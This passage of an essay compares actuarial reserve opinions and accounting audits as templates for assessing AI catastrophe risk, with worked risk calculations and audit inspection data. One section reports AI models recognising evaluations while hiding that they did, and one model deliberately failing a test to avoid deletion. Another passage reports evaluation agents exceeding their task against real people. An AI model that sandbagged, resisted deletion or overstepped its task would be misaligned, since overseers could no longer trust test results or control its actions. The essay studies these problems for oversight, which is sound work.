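The Independent's *No further action to be taken against Equitable Life actuaries* reports that the disciplinary board later closed its cases against actuaries who had advised the government and the society's auditor, saying there was "no realistic prospect" of an adverse finding. A tribunal needs proof of misconduct by one person, but several people can each do an acceptable job while nobody asks the important question. Misconduct would be even harder to prove in long-term care, because an actuary who used the same assumption as every competitor could fairly say it was accepted practice.

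Some breaches should be easy to detect. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries charged one member with acting as a company's Chief Actuary from May 2016 to August 2019 without the required certificate. Someone could find such a gap in an afternoon by comparing a list of office-holders with a list of certificates. A regulator of AI assessors could run that comparison every day and refuse to accept a signature from anyone not on the register.

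In the United States, the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints against actuaries. It can dismiss a case, counsel the actuary privately, or recommend a reprimand, suspension or expulsion to the bodies the actuary belongs to, which decide. Much of its work is advising actuaries confidentially when they ask what they should do. This advice may prevent more harm than the punishments do, because an actuary who asks before signing a doubtful opinion can still change it. A similar service would be worth creating for AI assessors, who will face situations that no standard covers and may have few colleagues outside the developer to ask.

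Complaints depend on someone noticing a problem, and Morris thought compulsory review by a second actuary was a better safeguard. When the FSA abolished the appointed actuary for life insurers in December 2004, it also required their auditors to take advice from a "Reviewing Actuary", a change he strongly supported. Canada's three-yearly reviews serve the same purpose. For other actuarial work in Britain, the Institute and Faculty mostly lets actuaries judge whether their work needs a review.

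Review is best at catching errors that a competent colleague would not have made. A competent reviewer would very likely have asked Equitable Life why it was reserving £100 million against a possible £1.5 billion, and would have asked HIH's consultant for his assumptions. But that reviewer might well have approved a long-term care premium in 1995, after checking that the lapse rate matched the one other insurers used.

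This evidence doesn't show how often appointed actuaries succeed. If an actuary persuades a board to add £200 million to its reserves and the insurer survives a bad decade, no judge writes a report about it. Failed insurers are a small and unusual sample, and a reader who knows only those cases may judge the profession too harshly. The profession's defenders can make the opposite mistake by crediting actuaries with every insurer that stayed solvent.

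Comparing outcomes before and after a reform might help, but governments tend to change many things at once after a disaster. Australia introduced its statutory actuary for general insurers in the same period as higher capital requirements and a much more aggressive regulator, so nobody can tell which of them has prevented another collapse like HIH's. A regulator of AI developers could collect the missing evidence from its first day by having assessors log each time their findings led a developer to repair a safeguard or delay a release.

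## Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe with actuarial tools

An actuary who signs an opinion on reserves confirms that the figure follows accepted actuarial standards. Nobody can yet confirm the same about an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to model risk with "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and risk, reports that experts have reached no consensus on which methods qualify. Several groups have nevertheless built methods that produce numerical estimates, and an assessor who had to sign an estimate now would start with one of those methods.

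### Scoring scenarios in bands

Engineers have long estimated the chance of accidents that have never happened. For the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into smaller failures, gives each a probability and combines them. American aviation rules use the same method to require that a failure that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put that at about 114,000 years of flying. No manufacturer tests an aircraft for that long, but its engineers can calculate the chance of such a failure from how often pumps, cables and computers fail.

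Nobody can take an AI model apart in this way. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces most of the failure rates with structured judgement. An assessment team works through a list of the system's features, such as its reasoning ability, its knowledge of biology and the tools it can use. The team imagines each feature at its plausible maximum, with the others fixed, asks what harm becomes possible, and writes out that harm as a chain of events.

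Next, the team gives each scenario one of six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. It also chooses a likelihood level. Most likelihood levels cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A table converts the severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. A 1-in-500 chance of killing at least 700 people is level 5, and the same chance of killing at least 3.5 million is level 7. Team members estimate separately and discuss any large differences. If they still disagree, they keep the highest well-justified estimate.

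Wisakanto and colleagues use bands to avoid the false precision of an exact probability for something unprecedented. The weakness of their report card is that it shows only the highest risk level among the scenarios for each group of features, whereas an actuary has to give an opinion on the total risk. Ten different scenarios, each with a 1-in-500 chance of killing at least 700 people, would together have a chance of about 1 in 50, but the card would show level 5, the same as for one such scenario. A careful reader might notice this from a second table, which counts the scenarios at each level.

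### Estimating damage in dollars

SaferAI, a research non-profit, expresses the risk of cyberattacks in dollars. Its researchers multiply four quantities:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 gangs each attack 50 small companies a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $300,000. Multiplying these four numbers gives an expected damage of $60 million a year. If AI raises each number by 20%, the damage roughly doubles, to $124 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack and found that no single factor consistently explained the increase. An assessor who tested only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed could therefore miss much of the increase.

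The researchers first estimated the damage without AI from threat reports and past cases. They then asked experts what it would mean in practice if a model could solve certain problems from Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks. For example, an expert might estimate that a model able to solve the hardest problem would raise the number of gangs from 200 to 260, and the expert would also give a low and a high figure. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

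Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They discussed their differences with a facilitator and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had language models play the experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the experts' estimates of how much AI adds to the total risk were in some cases more than ten times higher than the models'.

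People and language models mostly agreed about probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average. But the language models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than people's. Three of the four factors are such quantities, and if each were 70% lower, the result would be 37 times lower.

The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage by the most capable groups and ransomware attacks on large companies. The estimates fell partly because the simulated experts, which were language models, predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The models also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the estimate without AI. Part of the apparent fall in risk came from these narrower ranges, which left out a few very high values and so lowered the average.

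Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. An AI risk assessor most needs to know about extreme losses, but Murray and colleagues asked for ranges around the average yearly damage, which they point out is a poor way to learn about such losses.

### Forecasts and developers' own reports

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, without estimating each step that leads to it. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 12% among AI specialists and about 2% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so the numbers are of little use now,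 but a sixfold difference between two well-informed groups would be a problem for anyone who had to sign off on a single figure.

Conditional forecasts are more useful to an assessor. Murray and colleagues describe work in which Righetti and Halstead asked how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise under certain conditions. One was that AI increased the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Researchers can run a trial to test whether AI helps students that much, so experts have to judge only how much the risk would rise if it did.

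Developers' risk reports generally focus on what a model can do. The developer tests for dangerous abilities and, if the model reaches a set level, adds the safeguards that its published safety framework requires. The SaferAI researchers object that without measuring the risk, nobody can tell how far the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. It is also hard to tell how much developers disagree, because one may call a risk "low" at 1 in 100 and another only at 1 in 100,000.

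### A worked example

Suppose an assessor wants to estimate how often people will use a developer's model to cause mass death. All the numbers are invented:

| Quantity | Best guess | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Share where the model could give decisive help | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| Share of those where the safeguards fail | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| Share of those that then cause a catastrophe | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
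| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 2.5 |

The best guess is one catastrophe every 1,000 years. Using all the low values gives one every 10 million years, and using all the high values gives five every two years. If the highest rate were right, the chance of a year without a catastrophe would be only about 8%, so even one such year would be good evidence against it.

The highest figure is 25 million times the lowest, but this overstates the uncertainty because reaching either extreme requires all four quantities to be at the same end of their ranges. If the four are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale (so that 1 to 10 attempts is as likely as 10 to 100), the chance that all four fall in the top tenth of their ranges is 1 in 10,000. Usually a high value at one step partly offsets a low value at another. Under these assumptions,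 the annual risk is between about 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 34 in 90% of cases.

The top of that narrower range is still about 3,500 times the bottom. Independent uncertainties partly cancel when multiplied, but each one still widens the combined range. As a rule of thumb, four steps that are each uncertain by a factor of 100 produce a combined range of about 100², or 10,000, instead of 100⁴, or 100 million. Even if tests removed the uncertainty from one step by establishing that the safeguards fail exactly 10% of the time, the range would narrow only from a factor of about 3,500 to about 1,400.

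Multiplying the best guesses also understates the average. It gives 0.001 catastrophes a year, but the average under the same assumptions is about 0.007, because a few combinations of high values raise the average far more than the low ones reduce it. An insurer that based its premium on 0.001 would charge far too little, and a regulator that compared 0.001 with a legal limit would underestimate the risk.

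Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume the steps are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, a more capable AI model might attract more attempts and also help decisively in more of them. If all four quantities rose and fell exactly together, the 90% range would run from about a 1 in 4 million chance per year to about one catastrophe a year, which is almost as wide as the range between the extremes. Other correlations, such as skilled groups needing less help, would narrow the range.

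An assessor can represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that cause it. Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with SaferAI's. A network can show, for example, how a new defence changes several later steps at once, but it needs many more numbers. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with ten needs 1,024. With so little data, experts would have to guess most of them.

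### Four obstacles for actuaries

#### No comparable losses

When actuaries have little data of their own, they use wider claims records or well-tested science, but an AI risk assessor has neither for the whole chain of events leading to a catastrophe. Incident databases exist, but participants in the workshop warned that developers may publicise good results and leave out failures. A database may also record an attack but not what AI contributed to it.

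To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, researchers need to know how well attackers do without it. Even these data are becoming harder to collect as criminals start using AI for routine work, leaving fewer unassisted attacks to study. Researchers may then have to compare how volunteers perform with and without a model, which they can't safely do for a real attack on a power grid.

#### Risk that changes between assessments

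The evaluator METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. An actuary who signs a yearly opinion on car insurance doesn't have to allow for cars changing that quickly.

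Longer tasks don't translate directly into a higher risk of catastrophe. But suppose that in the worked example the number of attempts doubles within a year, and the share of them in which the model could give decisive help rises from 10% to 30%. The expected number of catastrophes would be six times higher before the next annual opinion was due. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so an assessment at release may come too late.

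An assessor could respond by making each opinion expire under stated conditions, such as when the developer gives the model a new tool or when a newer version passes a set score on a test of hacking or biology. SaferAI's method suits this because it already links test scores to risk. However, once a model can solve every problem in a test, the assessor needs a harder test to detect more progress.

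#### Failures shared by every copy

An insurer covering 100,000 houses can rely on most of them not burning down in the same year. But an AI developer may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weaknesses, and an attacker who finds a way past the safeguards can post the method online for others to use.

Suppose ten groups try to get past a model's safeguards in a year, and each has a 10% chance. If their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they all depend on the same flaw, there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists and all ten get through, and a 90% chance that none does. One group succeeds on average in both cases, but a shared flaw is much more dangerous when several attacks at once could overwhelm hospitals or emergency services.

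The second pattern would also produce a reassuring record, with nine quiet years out of ten on average. Unlike insuring more houses, adding users of the same model would not make the risk more predictable. But an assessor who finds the flaw in one copy has found it in all of them, and the developer can repair every copy it controls at once.

#### Models that suspect a test

Life insurers know that some applicants lie about smoking, but eventually they can see how many smokers and non-smokers die. An AI risk assessor may have to rely on tests in which the model behaves well because it detects signs of a test, and may never learn what it would have done otherwise.

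This already happens often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. It also describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test, then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion. Tests of ability can therefore mislead an assessor too.

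As with the 1,000 refused requests, 1,000 safe test results would put a model's failure rate below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 cases, and the assessor decides those results are not evidence of its normal behaviour, only 40 tests remain and the upper limit rises to about 7%. Ignoring all 960 may be too strict, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. However, the remaining 40 may also include tests that the model recognised without revealing it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that this problem gets harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models are likely to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

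### What assessors can still borrow

Scenarios are useful even before anyone quantifies them. If an assessor writes out 20 ways to cause an epidemic and 15 require the attacker to order DNA from a commercial supplier, screening orders would interrupt those 15. Critics can also check the list for missing scenarios. As in catastrophe modelling, the assessor can then estimate a rate and a range of harm for each scenario.

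Near misses can supply some of the missing data. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI says it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring evaluations in real time. It calls the incident one of several across the sector.

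To calculate an incident rate, an assessor would need to know the total number of test runs as well as the number that went wrong. Four serious incidents in 2,000 runs would be far more worrying than four in 2 million. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, because a laboratory that reports every minor fault could otherwise look less safe than one that reports nothing.

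Even good records of near misses cover only the early steps toward a catastrophe. Suppose developers report 12 serious near misses a year. If one in 1,000 such events would turn into a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.012 a year, and if one in 100,000 would, it is 0.00012. The records would show whether the number of near misses was rising or falling, but experts would still have to estimate what share would turn into catastrophes.

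Developers hold data on failed attacks that insurers would like to have. SaferAI's researchers complain that attackers and victims say little about failed attacks, which makes the success rate hard to calculate. A developer can log failed attempts to get past its safeguards as well as the successful ones it detects. If developers recorded these attempts in the same way and gave the totals to a regulator, assessors could use real data to estimate how often attempts to get past safeguards succeed. They would still miss undetected attacks and people who ran a model from downloaded weights.

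Assessors can also disclose their assumptions, as actuarial standards require, although a developer's secrets may limit how much the public sees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check the conclusions of such a report, but they can see how much of the evidence is missing.

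### Is a rough number worse than none?

Some writers in the actuarial bodies think actuaries' skills are suited to estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Actuaries are used to combining thin data with judgement, and to explaining to a board why a figure could be badly wrong. *Insuring AI* (Szpruch et al.) proposes that insurers price AI risks from measured signals about a system instead of waiting for a long record of claims. This could work well for common failures, such as a customer-service agent that gives wrong refunds, because claims would soon show whether the signals predicted losses. But an insurer could misprice the risk of a catastrophe for decades without finding out, because there might be no claims to test the price against.

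Sceptics say that a number not based on loss experience gives false precision. A minister who reads "0.001 a year" may treat it like the failure rate of an aircraft part, although it is based on four rough guesses. A developer that needs a result below 0.001 could lower its estimate of the share of attempts that succeed from 1% to 0.9%, and nobody could prove it wrong. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) finds that many methods for assessing AI risk remain theoretical or fit only one field, and have not been thoroughly tested in different organisations.

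SaferAI's researchers reply that numbers make disagreements easier to find. If two experts both call a risk "significant", they may not notice that one means 1 in 50 and the other 1 in 5,000. If they put a number on each step, they can see that they agree about the safeguards but disagree about how many people would attempt an attack. Specific predictions are also easier to prove wrong. If an assessor predicts that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold and the yearly totals barely change, the assessor has to explain why.

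A decision to release a model also implies a probability, as the price of cyber insurance does. Suppose a release would bring $5 billion in benefits over a year, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. A company that weighed only those two amounts and released the model would be acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 2,000. Its directors may never have discussed that figure and might be uncomfortable defending it.

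This is a good reason to publish estimates, but a weaker reason to let a professional sign one. A signature would give the number authority that a researcher's working paper doesn't have, which is what the sceptics fear. The assessor could limit that danger by signing only what the evidence supports. In the worked example, the assessor might state that the rate is probably between 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 34 a year if the steps are independent, that the developer has tested only the safeguards, and that the other three ranges are expert judgement.

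## The accounting audit compared with the actuarial opinion

Even a cautious statement about an AI model's risk depends on what the developer says about its tests. Someone has to do the kind of checking that accounting auditors do, and confirm that the developer ran the tests, kept all the results and released the same model it had tested.

### How an audit works

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and each figure is a statement that an auditor can test. If a furniture maker reports sales of $200 million, its managers are stating that the sales took place, that they belong to this year and that the customers have paid or will pay. The auditor compares a sample of invoices with the orders, delivery notes and bank records. A sale invoiced on 31 December for furniture that left the warehouse on 9 January probably belongs in next year's accounts. The auditor also tests the company's controls,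 such as whether one employee can both add a new supplier and pay it.

The auditor judges the accounts against accounting rules that neither the auditor nor the company wrote. The opinion states whether the accounts give a fair picture under those rules, apart from errors too small to matter to a reader. It offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. In a review, which is cheaper, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for odd figures, and gives only "limited assurance". A clean opinion doesn't mean that the company is well run or a good investment.

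Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The PCAOB sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States and inspects their work.

### Auditing an estimate

Some figures in the accounts, including an insurer's reserve, are estimates because they depend on the future. The PCAOB's *AS 2501* and the international standard, ISA 540, give auditors the same three ways to test an estimate. The invented insurer that set aside $94.5 million for unpaid claims can serve as an example.

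The auditor can test the company's own process by checking the payment data and asking whether the managers have a reasonable basis for assuming that claims will grow by a factor of 1.1 in their last period. The auditor can also make an independent estimate, which can be a range as long as it contains only reasonable outcomes. A third option is to look at what happened between the end of the year and the signing of the opinion. If the insurer expected to pay $76.5 million over the next year and has paid $50 million by the end of February, the reserve looks too low.

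The auditor must also look for bias across all the company's estimates. A reserve of $78 million might be reasonable when the range is $77 million to $112 million. But if the allowances for bad debts and lawsuits are also at the low end of their ranges, the managers are probably choosing figures to increase reported profit. Actuaries who give an opinion only on reserves do not see those other estimates.

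The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors may anchor on the managers' figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. An auditor who starts from $94.5 million and asks whether it is reasonable may never ask what figure they would have reached without seeing the managers' number.

An insurer uses both professions. An actuary produces the estimate or gives an opinion on the managers' figure. The auditor then checks the figure, often with the help of a second actuary, though HIH's auditor did not hire one. *AS 2501* refers auditors to separate rules for evaluating work by the company's specialist and for using a specialist of their own. The second actuary is important because an accountant can confirm that the payment data are correct but may not be able to judge the factor of 1.1.

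The auditor's check of an insurer's reserves can fail even at a large audit firm. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that inspectors in 2025 found faults in EY's testing of insurance reserves. The auditor's actuary may also have learned the same methods as the insurer's actuary, so both could accept a mistaken assumption shared across the industry, as happened in long-term care insurance.

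### Warnings before a company fails

A company normally prepares its accounts on the assumption that it will stay in business as a "going concern". The auditor has to add a warning if there is substantial doubt that it will. This warning is the closest an ordinary audit comes to predicting disaster, so its past accuracy is useful evidence for anyone who wants auditors to judge AI risk.

The PCAOB's *AS 2415* limits the auditor's duty to evaluate whether a company can stay in business to one year after the date of the accounts. If the auditor signs the accounts for a year ending 31 December on the following 31 March, only nine months of that one-year period are left. Under the standard, the auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events" and needn't design tests solely to find signs of failure. Auditors can rely on what they notice while checking other things.

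The IAASB (2025), which sets international auditing standards, has strengthened its rule in response to corporate failures. The new version applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. According to an IAASB fact sheet, auditors will have to evaluate a management assessment that covers at least twelve months from the approval of the accounts.

Researchers have measured how often failed companies had received a warning from their auditors. Ryu and Clifton, in *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting*, examined American bankruptcies. Brackley, Jabbour and Ji (2024), in *Reward for failure*, studied the largest listed British companies to collapse, and Bosman, in *Accountability under pressure*, studied Dutch organisations legally required to have an audit.

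| Study | Sample | Share with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ryu and Clifton | 462 US bankruptcies, 1990–2020 | 49% |
| Brackley and colleagues | 250 UK collapses, 2010–2022 | About 25% |
| Bosman | 62 Dutch audit opinions filed for the year before a bankruptcy, 2012–2020 | 37% |

The Big Four accounting firms, the largest in the world, are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In the American sample they warned in 43% of cases, against 62% for other auditors, and from 2017 to 2019 they warned in only nine of 34 cases. In Britain, firms outside the Big Four did worse, at 17%, while the Big Four ranged from 20% at EY to 38% at KPMG. It is therefore hard to attribute the missed warnings to firm size alone.

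The Dutch sample is small because most failing companies never published a final audit opinion. Of 572 bankrupt organisations, only 62 filed one for their last year. The fashion company Mexx did not. Deloitte had privately warned Mexx's managers about eight months before the bankruptcy, but the public register showed only unaudited accounts. In Britain or Canada, an insurer's actuary with the same worry might have had to tell the regulator.

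These rates can make auditors look worse than they are. A company can fail because it lost its main customer after the auditor signed. An auditor who warned about every company would also score 100% in a sample of only failed companies. ICAEW, the British accountancy body, complained that the Sheffield study *Reward for failure* did not acknowledge the role of company directors.

A fair assessment of the warnings also counts the companies that received one and survived. Bosman found that 92% of 2,716 Dutch warnings were not followed by bankruptcy within three years of the date of the accounts. Bankruptcies came to about 0.31% of Dutch audits a year, or just under 1% over three years, so a warned company was still roughly eight times as likely to go bankrupt as an audited company in general. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* (2025) also finds that warnings improve forecasts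 of default, especially for companies that few financial analysts follow.

The warnings include no probability, which makes the auditors' judgement hard to test. If auditors had attached probabilities to those 2,716 warnings, researchers could check whether companies given a 10% chance of failure failed about 10% of the time.

### An audit for frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, is the most detailed plan for applying the audit to AI developers. Auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true. They would also evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The plan covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

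The auditors would examine the whole company, because a true finding about one model can mislead. Even if they confirm that a developer's public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, the developer may run an internal version without the filters, give a customer a modified copy, or relax a filter a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at computing records as well as models, since unexplained chip use could reveal an undisclosed training run. They also want auditors to interview staff, because a written rule for approving releases shows little about how managers behave when a launch is late.

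The plan has four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to one system's outputs and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with deeper technical access, internal safety documents and interviews | Selective reporting of good results, or careless safety work | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
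| 3. High | Several years, with full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

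Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

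Under accounting standards, an auditor who can't get enough evidence may have to qualify the opinion or refuse to give one. The AI plan would similarly have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason. It would also attach conditions to each finding, such as the model version and filter settings, and downgrade the finding once they no longer hold. Opinions on reserves are less flexible because an actuary values claims as of a fixed date and normally waits a year to value them again.

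A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of firms that did poor work. Governments would approve its standards. It could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and audit industries, to keep those it oversees from controlling it.

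### Auditors inside the company

Many large companies also employ internal auditors, who check how the company manages its risks and report to the board. Jonas Schuett was among the first to suggest this for AI developers, in 2024. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work out how it might operate. They point to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to assign responsibility for giving the board assurance about how they manage the most serious risks. The code lets developers decide who should do this work.

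Internal auditors could check a developer's models, the systems around them and how its managers make decisions. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing ways past its safeguards. Controls on who can copy a model's weights change more slowly, and the rules on who may block a release change more slowly still. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest checking each at a different frequency. They see advantages in a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists, because the head could see the most sensitive material and show the specialists only what they need.

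Like an employed appointed actuary, an internal auditor would have good access to evidence and draw a salary from the company. But the public would not normally see the auditor's findings, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself.

### The two models side by side

| | Accounting audit | Actuarial opinion on reserves |
|---|---|---|
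| Object | Managers' statements about the company's finances | An estimate of future payments |
| Evidence | Invoices, contracts, bank records and tests of controls | Past claims, wider experience and judgement about change |
| Yardstick | Detailed accounting rules | Whether the figure is reasonable under actuarial standards and insurance law |
| Feedback | Inspections, corrected accounts and, rarely, a collapse | Later claim payments, within a year for some kinds of insurance and after decades for others |
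| Independence | An outside firm with no shares in the client | An employee or a consultant |
| Who is told | Shareholders, the board and usually the public | The board and the insurance regulator |
| What a wrong opinion can cost the signer | Lawsuits, fines and loss of the right to audit | Lawsuits, professional discipline and loss of the right to sign |

Neither the accounting audit nor the actuarial opinion fits AI perfectly. AI safety has no detailed rulebook that auditors could test a developer against, and no record of later payments that actuaries could use to correct their estimates.

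### The case for each

The public mainly wants to know whether a developer's models will contribute to a catastrophe, which is a question about the future. Suppose a developer's policy allows a release if its filter blocks at least 95% of requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. An auditor tests the filter, finds that it blocks 97% and confirms that the developer has followed its policy. If people make 10,000 such requests a year, 300 will get through. The auditor's finding is correct, but it doesn't show whether 300 is too many or whether 95% was a sensible limit. An AI risk assessor would have to address those questions, because an estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on what people could do with the model's responses to those 300 requests.

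Stricter laws would reduce this problem, but few exist. Brundage and colleagues note that current rules generally require developers to have a safety policy but specify little about its content. Their paper would let auditors compare a developer with its peers as well as with its own policy, although this would help little if the whole industry's practices were too weak. The paper also expects an auditor to be able to say whether the risk from a company's models is low. That is a forecast, so the auditor needs a method for estimating risk and a definition of "low".

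The argument for auditors is that much of what goes wrong is a matter of fact. A developer may have switched off a filter for some customers, tested a different version of the model, or left its weights on a poorly protected server. Two competent auditors with the same access should agree on whether any of these happened. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, two reasonable estimates of the catastrophe risk could differ by a factor of about 3,500. A government could require checks of the facts now, while researchers argue about the forecast. But auditors may spend their time on whatever is easiest to verify and leave out a more serious risk that no checklist covers.

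Auditors also follow stricter rules on independence. An American insurer's own employee can sign its actuarial opinion but not its audit. Auditors can't own shares in their clients and face limits on what other services they can sell them. Some codes treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. Brundage and colleagues would adopt most of these restrictions but doubt that a 10% or 15% threshold would work, because there are so few frontier developers. They want research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they check, and from level 3 someone other than the company would have to pay.

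The client still usually chooses and pays its accounting auditor. Brackley and colleagues report that the British Big Four earned 75% to 85% of their revenue from services other than audit. Fines for poor audits averaged 0.16% of the firms' revenue from 2015 to 2022, which a partner would barely notice. An AI regulator that copied the accountants' rules would need penalties large enough to affect the people who sign the assessments.

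### A caution from audit inspections

The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion. These are the results for the Big Four and two smaller firms, according to Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
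| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Poor testing of estimates was among the most common faults at BDO and Grant Thornton. Across all the firms it inspected in 2024, the PCAOB found problems in 39% of audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Of the brokerage firm audits inspected in 2025, 66% had faults, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

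The PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte that a fault of this kind doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. An auditor can fail to check a figure that is correct. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the fault rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, the inspected firms are large and experienced and work under detailed rules, while AI auditors would start without that experience or such rules.

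The improvement in 2025 may also be a warning. The combined rate for the Big Four fell from 20% to 8% in one year, far too much to be chance. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient, but acknowledges that this explanation is speculative. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB and had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to shed staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the board removed any.

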